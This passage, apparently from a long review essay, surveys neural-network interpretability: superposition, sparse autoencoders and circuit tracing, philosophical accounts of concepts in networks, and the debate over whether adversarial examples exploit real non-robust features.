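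Freiesleben notes that the average loss for a category was only about 8%, and infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. Zhou and colleagues' tests on groups of units suggest otherwise. Removing the five most important units for a category lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect. But Zhou and colleagues chose the important units for the damage their removal caused, not for matching a concept. The experiment therefore shows that a few units can matter a great deal to one category, but not that these units do what their labels suggest.

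Other researchers asked whether accurate networks need specialised units at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit favours one category:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. Selectivity is 1 if the unit responds to only one category and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing highly selective units tended to do less damage than removing other units, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and importance. The researchers also trained 200 networks of the same design. Removing units did less damage to the five networks that performed best on new images than to the five that performed worst.

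Removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether selective units had to develop during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised the accuracy of one network by more than two percentage points. In another, they reduced average selectivity to two fifths of its usual level with no loss of accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of around two points. Encouraging selectivity made every network they tested less accurate. They also searched for highly selective combinations of units and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too, rather than just moving it out of single units.

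These experiments measured selectivity for categories, not for nameable features. A wheel detector has a clear meaning but low category selectivity, because it responds to cars, bicycles and lorries. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features. The results therefore show that networks do not need units devoted to single categories, but leave open whether they need units, or directions, for features such as wheels.

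Feature visualisation, one of the main methods Olah and colleagues used to interpret units, also has problems. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a unit's activation, until the picture seems to show what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added small circuits to InceptionV1 that made its last layer produce unrelated visualisations, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In the unaltered network, they compared activations for a category's visualisation with activations for photographs of that category. In the first two thirds of the layers, these differed about as much as activations for photographs of different categories.

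Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least is generally not enough to predict its response to other inputs. They recommend using visualisations to suggest interpretations, but not to confirm them. Their result is a serious problem for any unit named from a visualisation alone. The evidence for curve detectors is stronger because it includes real photographs, drawn curves and the network's weights.

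### How overlapping directions store more features

Olah and colleagues had already found units that did not fit the idea of one unit per feature. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It seems to respond to each of these separately rather than to something they share, because its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic.

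The car detector suggested how these units might arise. In one layer, a single unit clearly detects cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network does not need a separate unit for cars. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

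Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce it. They generated artificial data with n features, x₁ to xₙ. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high S makes the features sparse, meaning that they are rarely present. The network has to compress the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

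h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W assigns each feature i a direction Wᵢ in the smaller space, and the compressed version h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To recover a feature, the network measures how far h points in that feature's direction and adds an adjustable constant, b. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

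L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If the directions of two features are at right angles, neither feature affects the other's reading. Otherwise, when feature j is present, it changes the reading for feature i by (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ, an unwanted contribution called interference. Training has to balance the benefit of storing another feature against the interference it causes.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one number to store them in. The network could store only the first feature and always output the average value for the second, or it could give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, h is positive and the network recovers it exactly, while ReLU sets the reading for the second to zero. If only the second is present, h is negative, so the network recovers the second exactly and ReLU sets the reading for the first to zero. The method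 fails only when both are present. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the network outputs 0.3 and 0.

Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. The definitions above give an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4 if the network stores only one feature and p²/3 if it stores both.

| How often each feature is present | Error when storing one feature | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
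| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better than leaving one feature out whenever each feature's probability p of being present is below about 57%. For rare features, the error from leaving one out falls in proportion to p, but the error from sharing falls in proportion to p², because the features interfere only when both are present. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem and found sharp transitions between ignoring the extra feature, sharing the space and giving the feature its own dimension, as its sparsity and importance varied.

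They also tried storing five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. When only one feature in the pentagon is active, its two neighbours get a false reading of about 0.3 times its value, which a negative b can remove. The other two features get a negative reading, which ReLU sets to zero.

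A space with m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. If k other features are active at full strength, their interference partly cancels, as independent errors do in an average, leaving a typical total of √(k/m). With 10,000 dimensions and 100 active features, the total is a tenth of the strength of a fully active feature. Interference depends mainly on how many features are active at once, so a network can store very many features if most are usually absent.

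This theory can explain why some units are readable and others are not. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favors aligning features with units, while having fewer units than features favors spreading features across several units. Alignment with units would explain why Bau and colleagues found more concepts along single units than along random directions.

Tests on single units cannot distinguish superposition from a decision based on many weak cues, because no single unit seems to matter much in either case. Under superposition, the small changes in many units can be parts of one strong feature, which the next layer recovers by adding them up with the right weights, whereas with weak cues each change is a separate piece of evidence about the answer.

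The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues built sparse features into the data, and they say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. They also report preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Superposition doesn't require features that people understand. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining a feature as a human concept, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might use a chemical structure that nobody understands yet.

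Units can also become polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), superposition is a widely accepted explanation, but earlier work found that noise or a pressure towards sparse activations during training can produce polysemantic units by accident. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the units were still not cleanly interpretable.

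Bricken and colleagues explain this with a single on-off unit and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the unit responds only to A, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two meanings in one unit therefore gives better predictions even without superposition. They concluded that preventing superposition would not be enough to produce a readable language model, and decided to look for the features after training.

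### Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder

If networks store nameable features in superposition, a layer's activations should break down into a large dictionary of directions, most of which people can interpret. Only a few entries should be active on any one input, because superposition works badly when many features are present at once. Changing an entry should also affect the network's behaviour in the way its name suggests. We would have no reason to expect this if the named features were only loosely related to what the network uses.

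A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to build such a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains the reasoning: because superposition requires sparse features, researchers may be able to recover them by finding directions that can rebuild every activation pattern from just a few entries at a time. The autoencoder takes a list of activations x from the original network and calculates how active each dictionary entry is:

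fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, multiplied by these values:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

If each dᵢ has length 1, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total activity of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers do not specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn, so they find out what an entry means after training, by examining the inputs that activate it.

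Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a small language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model had one layer with 512 units, many of which were hard to interpret. For example, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on activations from eight billion tokens, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries, and examined a dictionary with 4,096 entries in detail.

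One of its entries responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single unit responded in the same way. The entry's direction gave noticeable weight to at least 27 units, and the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how they affect the model's output, so changing an entry is a separate test of its meaning. Removing the Arabic entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Fixing the entry at its highest observed value made the model continue a list of the numbers 1 to 10 in Arabic script. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a very similar entry there, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two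 entries' activity.

The entry did not cover all Arabic text. For example, it was inactive on a common prefix meaning "the", where another Arabic entry was active. Bricken and colleagues chose this entry, along with ones for Hebrew script, DNA sequences and a type of computer encoding, because they were easy to test. These examples show that the method can recover readable features spread across many units, but they do not show how many of the other entries are equally clear.

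In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of the model. In the largest, 65% of the entries were inactive on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, as superposition would predict. This is less than 0.001% of the largest dictionary, but far more than most people would want in an explanation of a single decision. Together, the entries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The remainder could include features the dictionaries missed, and Templeton and colleagues say their set of features is incomplete.

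Many entries had specific meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to neuroscience, tourist attractions, transport infrastructure, sarcasm, and errors in computer code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages. An entry for security flaws responded to both vulnerable code and general discussions of the subject, so it was not just detecting particular words.

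Changing the entries often had the expected effect. When the researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge entry to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising or lowering entries for deception, bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) also changed its answers. However, forcing an entry to an artificially high value shows that it can influence the output, but not how much it contributes when the model answers normally.

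### Tracing how features lead to an answer

Explaining an answer also requires knowing how one feature activates another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that trace these connections. One method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. Researchers can replace parts of the model with transcoders, trace how the active entries affect each other, and graph the most important connections. They then test the graph by changing entries in the original model.

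In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this kind of circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer in the way its name suggested.

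In another test, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model had therefore selected a possible rhyme in advance and used it to shape the line.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. To make the graphs readable, the researchers removed less important connections and grouped related features by hand, so a label such as "Texas" can stand for several dictionary entries.

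## The view that networks learn some human concepts and much else

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing to find many features that people can name, but much of each model remains unexplained. Better tools might let them name the rest. Or networks may use some human concepts alongside other features and ways of computing that no list of concepts would capture. People who hold this middle view mostly accept the experiments described so far, but argue about what the experiments show and what it takes for a network to have a concept.

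### Four kinds of feature

Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes, and lists four kinds of feature it could use:

- features that define the category, such as the shape of the object
- features that predict the category and that people also use, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater
- features that predict the category but that people do not use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters
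- spurious features, which predict the category only in a particular collection of images, such as a background colour that most of the shoe photographs happen to share

These kinds do not correspond to what people can interpret. A background colour is easy to name, and a texture that nobody relies on may also be easy to name. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts can grow. The high-low frequency pattern that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 became a human concept in this sense when they described it.

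Freiesleben's evidence includes transfer learning, in which engineers adjust a network trained for one task to do another. This works well even with little new data, which it would not do if the network had learned only spurious features. However, general features need not correspond to human concepts. As evidence that networks do learn some human concepts, Freiesleben cites concept activation vectors, which test whether shifting a network's activations towards a named concept changes its answer. Adversarial examples are the evidence that networks also learn features people do not use.

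Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all four kinds, and speculates that the useful concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do. Even if so, the larger group need not account for most of a network's accuracy. For example, networks kept most of their accuracy on medical images when Mouton and colleagues discouraged them from using non-robust features.

### When part of a network represents a concept

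Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when the input contains an instance of the concept (coactivation), and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). For example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

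The "part" can be a unit, a set of weights or any combination of these, so Freiesleben can accept that networks learn human concepts and still doubt that single units represent them. For example, a network's output can depend on whether a picture contains wheels even if no unit detects wheels. For single units, Freiesleben finds the evidence weak on both conditions, because the overlaps in network dissection are small and removing a unit usually reduces accuracy only slightly. A network whose units met both conditions would change Freiesleben's mind.

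Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, applied the two conditions to sparse autoencoder entries instead of units. They used Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, along with published dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had written a short description of each entry.

One entry, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its description well. It was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in English, and on coffee terms in German and Japanese. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but when the researchers strengthened the entry, the model wrote about coffee. When they suppressed the entry, the model ended a sentence about a Brazilian crop with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

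An entry in a later layer, described as "references to coffee", was also active on the word "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The entry apparently responds to the letters "coff". Another entry, supposedly for climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

These cases expose a gap in the coactivation condition, which requires a part to respond when the concept is present but not to stay inactive when it is absent. The condition should also require the second, because an entry that is nearly always active will respond to almost every mention of climate change. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that descriptions can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

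The entry that responds to "coffin" could be a coffee detector making a mistake or a detector of the letters "coff" working correctly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if it carries information, the network uses it, and it can misrepresent. But we can't call a response an error unless we already know what the pattern is supposed to stand for.

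Examples alone may never settle which concept a network has learned. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Photographs of airliners fit both descriptions. Räz suggests combining several methods and using synthetic images, which could include shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes. Each new test rules out some descriptions, but others will fit the results equally well.

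### Doing a concept's work without its meaning

A part of a network could meet both of Freiesleben's conditions on one task and still not have a concept in the ordinary sense. Someone with the concept of a tree can draw one, recognise one in winter, and connect new facts about trees with what they already know. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, therefore proposes a weaker description, the functional concept proxy, which is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in every task of a certain set but fails to do so in at least one task outside it.

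The main example is an image generator that Bau and colleagues studied in 2018. It was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. The researchers found units whose activity matched the trees in the generated pictures, and as they switched off more of these units, fewer trees appeared. The units therefore did what a concept of trees would do in the task of drawing scenes.

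The same generator had units that produced greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved its pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that a person would never connect beds with violet smudges when thinking of a bedroom. A system that treats both as parts of a bedroom has probably learned which patterns of pixels go together, and has no concept of a bed. Boge thinks it stretches the word "concept" too far to say that the system has one concept of beds and another of violet smudges.

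The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge suggests. If switching off some units removes the smudges and improves the picture, those units are partly responsible for the smudges, and we learn little about the units for trees. The definition also requires a task on which the proxy fails, and Boge mostly argues that such failures are likely rather than giving an example for the tree units.

Some evidence suggests that networks do learn connections between concepts. Räz notes that a network trained to label places learned to detect aeroplanes because they help to identify hangars and airfields, although "aeroplane" was not one of its categories. In the Dallas experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined features for a state with features for capital cities. This is close to the kind of recombination that Boge, following other philosophers, treats as a mark of concepts. Boge's doubts arose partly because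 networks at the time were trained for one narrow objective, and Boge allows that systems with several kinds of input could make it easier to credit networks with concepts.

Boge's term remains useful because it ties each claim to a set of tasks. For example, the claim that a direction plays the role of the concept of coffee when the model continues English sentences is testable and implies nothing about other tasks. The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge grants that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", but distinguishes it from networks because engineers built the door's proxy in, while networks develop theirs in training.

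A network could also develop such states for features that nobody has a concept of. Boge names this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following unintended cues from its trainer. An "actually smart Hans" would succeed because it had found real, general patterns that people could not recognise. Scientists could then predict something accurately without understanding it.

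### Directions and their meanings

Neither philosopher says what form a network's features take. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, takes up that question. Smith, who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis:

- Weak version: networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions.
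- Strong version: networks represent all, or the vast majority, of the features they use as directions.

Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. Smith calls this monosemanticity and treats it as a separate claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a vehicle, the internal state that carries a content, from the content, which is what that state stands for. In these terms, the linear hypotheses are about vehicles and monosemanticity is about content.

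Smith gives the example of a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The count is essential to the program, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network kept such a count along one direction, the strong hypothesis could be true of it, yet someone who looked only at the inputs that activated that direction might never work out what it was for.

If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity were both true, a large enough catalogue of named directions would describe the model completely. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many directions does not show that there is nothing else. Whether there is anything else is hard to check, because a method that looks for directions will return directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the common assumption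 that each activation pattern is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present, and notes that this assumption unifies probes, sparse autoencoders and several other techniques. The part of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that its dictionaries left unexplained could be undiscovered directions or something in another form. Barez and colleagues include curved, low-dimensional surfaces among the forms a feature can take.

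Barez and colleagues also define a feature as any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Every feature is then interpretable by definition, and the question becomes how much of the network consists of features. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how different disciplines understand representation, recommends that computer scientists specify which conception of representation they are using.

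### Nine combinations instead of six components

Even where directions exist and have clear names, a dictionary can list the wrong ones. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with six components, three for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square). A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape.

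This happens because the sparse autoencoder's training objective penalises total activity. Suppose the six components are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation pattern for a red circle is the sum of "red" and "circle". A dictionary of the six components rebuilds this pattern exactly with two active entries, each with a value of 1, so their total activity is 2. A dictionary of the nine combinations has an entry that points halfway between "red" and "circle". That entry alone rebuilds the pattern exactly, at a value of √2, or about 1.41. A suitable constant keeps the entry at zero for red squares and blue circles. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the network uses six components.

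Someone who inspected the nine entries would find all of them readable and might conclude that the network had no general representation of red. Leaving red circles out of the dictionary's training data would expose the mistake, because the six components could still rebuild a red circle, while the other dictionary would have no entry for it.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Ten colours and ten shapes are only 20 components, but they form 100 combinations. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every example in the data. Smith compares this to a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name and cannot see why that is the opposite of a number system.

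Real dictionaries divide concepts more finely as they grow. Ronge and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million entries, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Larger dictionaries may reveal finer features that the model uses, or they may store combinations of features that the model keeps separate. We cannot tell which from the names of the entries, because entries of both kinds can be readable.

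### Rules that are written nowhere

The strong hypothesis also assumes that a network represents all its knowledge explicitly, in identifiable internal states. Smith doubts this, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A system represents a rule tacitly if it is disposed to behave as the rule requires but has no internal state that explicitly represents the rule.

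A network that plays chess very likely has an internal record of the board. That record cannot fully explain how the network plays, because choosing a move from an internal board is much the same problem as choosing one from the real board. The network might look up and apply a stored rule for how knights move, or it might have a collection of circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal knight moves, though none of them contains the general rule. In the second case, a researcher could find directions for the position of every piece and for the chosen move, but no direction for the knight rule.

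Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero prefers one move because a long search gave better results for it, there may be no internal state that stores this reason. Something must record the decision, but that record only shows which move was chosen. The example shows that a system can act for reasons it does not store. However, engineers built the search around the network, so the example is not evidence that networks themselves work this way. Smith offers it only as a clear example of tacit computation.

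In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) sets out a test, based on work by the philosopher Martin Davies, that distinguishes tacit knowledge of a rule from merely correct behaviour. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal mechanism is responsible for all the cases the rule covers. A system that had memorised each case separately would give the same answers, but changing one of its mechanisms would affect only one case.

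Budding applies the test to an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to rephrased questions and left most other facts unchanged, as expected if a single mechanism handled all questions about the tower's location. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and later researchers found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model stored the fact.

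Davies thought that networks with distributed codes could not pass the test. Their pattern for coffee changes with the context, as in Smolensky's example of the cup, so no fixed internal property could make the same mechanism process every mention of coffee. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, because language models place words with similar meanings close together and seem to process them in similar ways.

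To test a chess network, one would disable a mechanism and see whether the network stopped handling knight moves correctly in all positions or only in some. If it failed in all of them, the network would have tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense. If each mechanism covered only some positions, the network's grasp of the rule would be tacit in the way Smith describes, and there would be no single part to label. Budding adds that even a single shared mechanism need not have a meaning that people can state.

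### How the concept feature recognises the concept

Smith raises another objection, which applies even to a feature that is a single direction with a clear name. Suppose we explain how a network recognises Arabic by saying that it has an Arabic feature. We can then ask how that feature recognises Arabic, and if the answer is another Arabic feature, the explanation never ends. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the idea of explaining sight by a little person in the head who watches what the eyes send in.

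The best reply is that each step can be simpler than the one before. InceptionV1's car detector depends on detectors for windows and wheels, rather than on an earlier car detector. Those depend on simpler detectors, down to units that compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels. None of the units' arithmetic requires an understanding of cars. The chain is finite and ends at the pixels.

This reply defeats the claim that explaining recognition by features must lead to an infinite regress. But it places the explanation in the connections between features, which a list of feature names leaves out. A feature that checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet works very differently from one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar, even if both deserve the label "Arabic". The objection therefore counts against treating a catalogue of features as a complete account, but not against explanations using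 circuits that show how each feature arises from simpler ones.

Smith later wrote in a review of the post that it should have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong, and that the regress had probably always been fatal to versions that included monosemanticity. Smith found it more defensible to say that directions are the main format in which a model computes, without claiming to know what the directions mean, but remained sceptical of that too.

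*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) gives some support to this more modest version. If a model has a definite set of basic features, increasingly large sparse autoencoders should recover a growing set of entries that stay the same from one size to the next. The paper reports this pattern in two large embedding models, which turn inputs into lists of numbers, and also finds shared features when the training data differ. These results would be hard to explain if each autoencoder's dictionary divided the activations arbitrarily. But a stable entry may not be readable. It may not be basic either, since a common combination such as "red circle" could also reappear in every dictionary large enough to hold it.

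## Whether unreadable features belong to the data or to the network

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in the data that predict the label. Superposition is another possible explanation. An attacker could exploit interference between overlapping features in the network, even if people could name every one of those features.

If the unreadable features are real patterns in images, better methods of reading networks will not make them familiar, and a faithful explanation will have to include things people cannot see. If they are interference among readable features, the experiment in which networks learned to classify photographs from images that looked mislabelled no longer supports the view that classifiers depend on unreadable features, and that experiment is the main evidence for the view.

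### Attacks that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test that experiment and published six comments in Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Two commenters, Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, were sceptical at first, but each independently reproduced the effect, and the dispute since then has been about its meaning.

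In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue that at least some attacks must change properties that help to classify real images, because new networks trained on the altered images did well on ordinary photographs. An attacker can also fool a network by changing a property that has a large weight in the network but is unrelated to the label in ordinary photographs. A new network trained on images altered in that way would learn a useless rule and fail on ordinary photographs.

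Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other attacks do exploit useless properties. An ordinary attack adjusts the pixels until one network gives the answer the attacker wants. Nakkiran's attack also required that ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, keep giving the right answer. The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how accurately a new network classifies ordinary photographs after training on altered images with fixed targets.

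| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit on each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, limit on the total change | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on the total change | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The networks trained on Nakkiran's images scored below the 10% accuracy that guessing would give, because they had learned to call the visible objects by the wrong names, as people would have from the same images. More than 70% of their answers matched the shifted labels.

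Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden cues. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse almost any answer. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, and the images contributed only their noise.

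Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that gives the same value on every natural image but changes sharply when the image is altered slightly. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although it detects nothing in natural images that the robust feature doesn't. The definition therefore cannot settle whether a non-robust feature belongs to the data.

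Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data alone are responsible. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their view, because the attacks that did not fool new networks were also the ones from which new networks learned nothing. This seems right, because a new network should be fooled by and learn from a pattern in the photographs, but not a pattern that exists only in another network's weights.

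*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tested whether attacks survive the small crops, rotations, flips and colour changes that engineers routinely use in training. After these changes, the network returned to the correct answer for 86% of attacks built by Nakkiran's method, compared with 4.5% of ordinary attacks. Very weak attacks often exploited quirks of a single network, whereas stronger ones mostly changed features that several networks shared.

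### Visible features that leak into the altered images

An altered image might also teach a new network about features that people can easily name, even if the alteration is too faint to see. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a network label a dog as an aeroplane. The attack may tint the picture slightly blue, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky.

The original team used a simple example to show how such a leak would happen. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero for that label before the attack. After the attack it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog". The visible feature is now weakly correlated with the label, and a network can learn from that correlation.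 With fixed targets, every dog is labelled "cat" and has a feature value of −0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates a dog, contradicting the label.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak with ten simple features that a small attack provably cannot reverse. A classifier that learned from these features alone, using the random-target images, reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The original result for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, although Goh uses 88% for comparison, which matches the original result for Restricted ImageNet. More complex visible features could have leaked more. The fixed-target result is more reliable because Goh found no leak there, with the classifier scoring 6.8%, below chance. Goh considered it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy in that case.

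Even that result does not show what the hidden features are like. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for them among features that tell trucks from frogs, considering only weighted sums of pixels. The usefulness of such a feature under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus the product of the attack's size and the feature's sensitivity. Goh split the data into its standard independent directions and found that the fragile directions were also poor predictors, so no single direction was both useful and non-robust.

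Goh could build such a feature either by adding up many fragile directions, each nearly useless alone, as in the pooling of weak cues, or by contaminating a good robust feature with a fragile, useless one. A contaminated feature predicts the label, and an attacker can reverse it, but all its predictive power comes from the robust part. If networks relied on contaminated features, there would be no unreadable signal to explain. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the fixed-target experiment shows these features can't be the full explanation. If they were, the attack would change only the useless part, the robust part would stay paired with the wrong label, and the new network would fail on real photographs, which it did not. The pooling of weak cues is therefore the better candidate, though Goh notes that no definition yet separates the two cases.

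### Features that help only one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained without labels. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that need none. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar activations to different versions of one picture, masked-image training teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. They used the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to make one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained each network on one of these sets, then trained a linear probe on its activations and tested the probe on ordinary photographs.

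The score for a set of features is the accuracy from training on those features divided by the accuracy the same kind of training achieves with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, non-robust features scored 0.65 with labelled training but only 0.14 with diffusion training, while robust features scored above 0.85 with both. Attacks likewise transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design that had learned in different ways.

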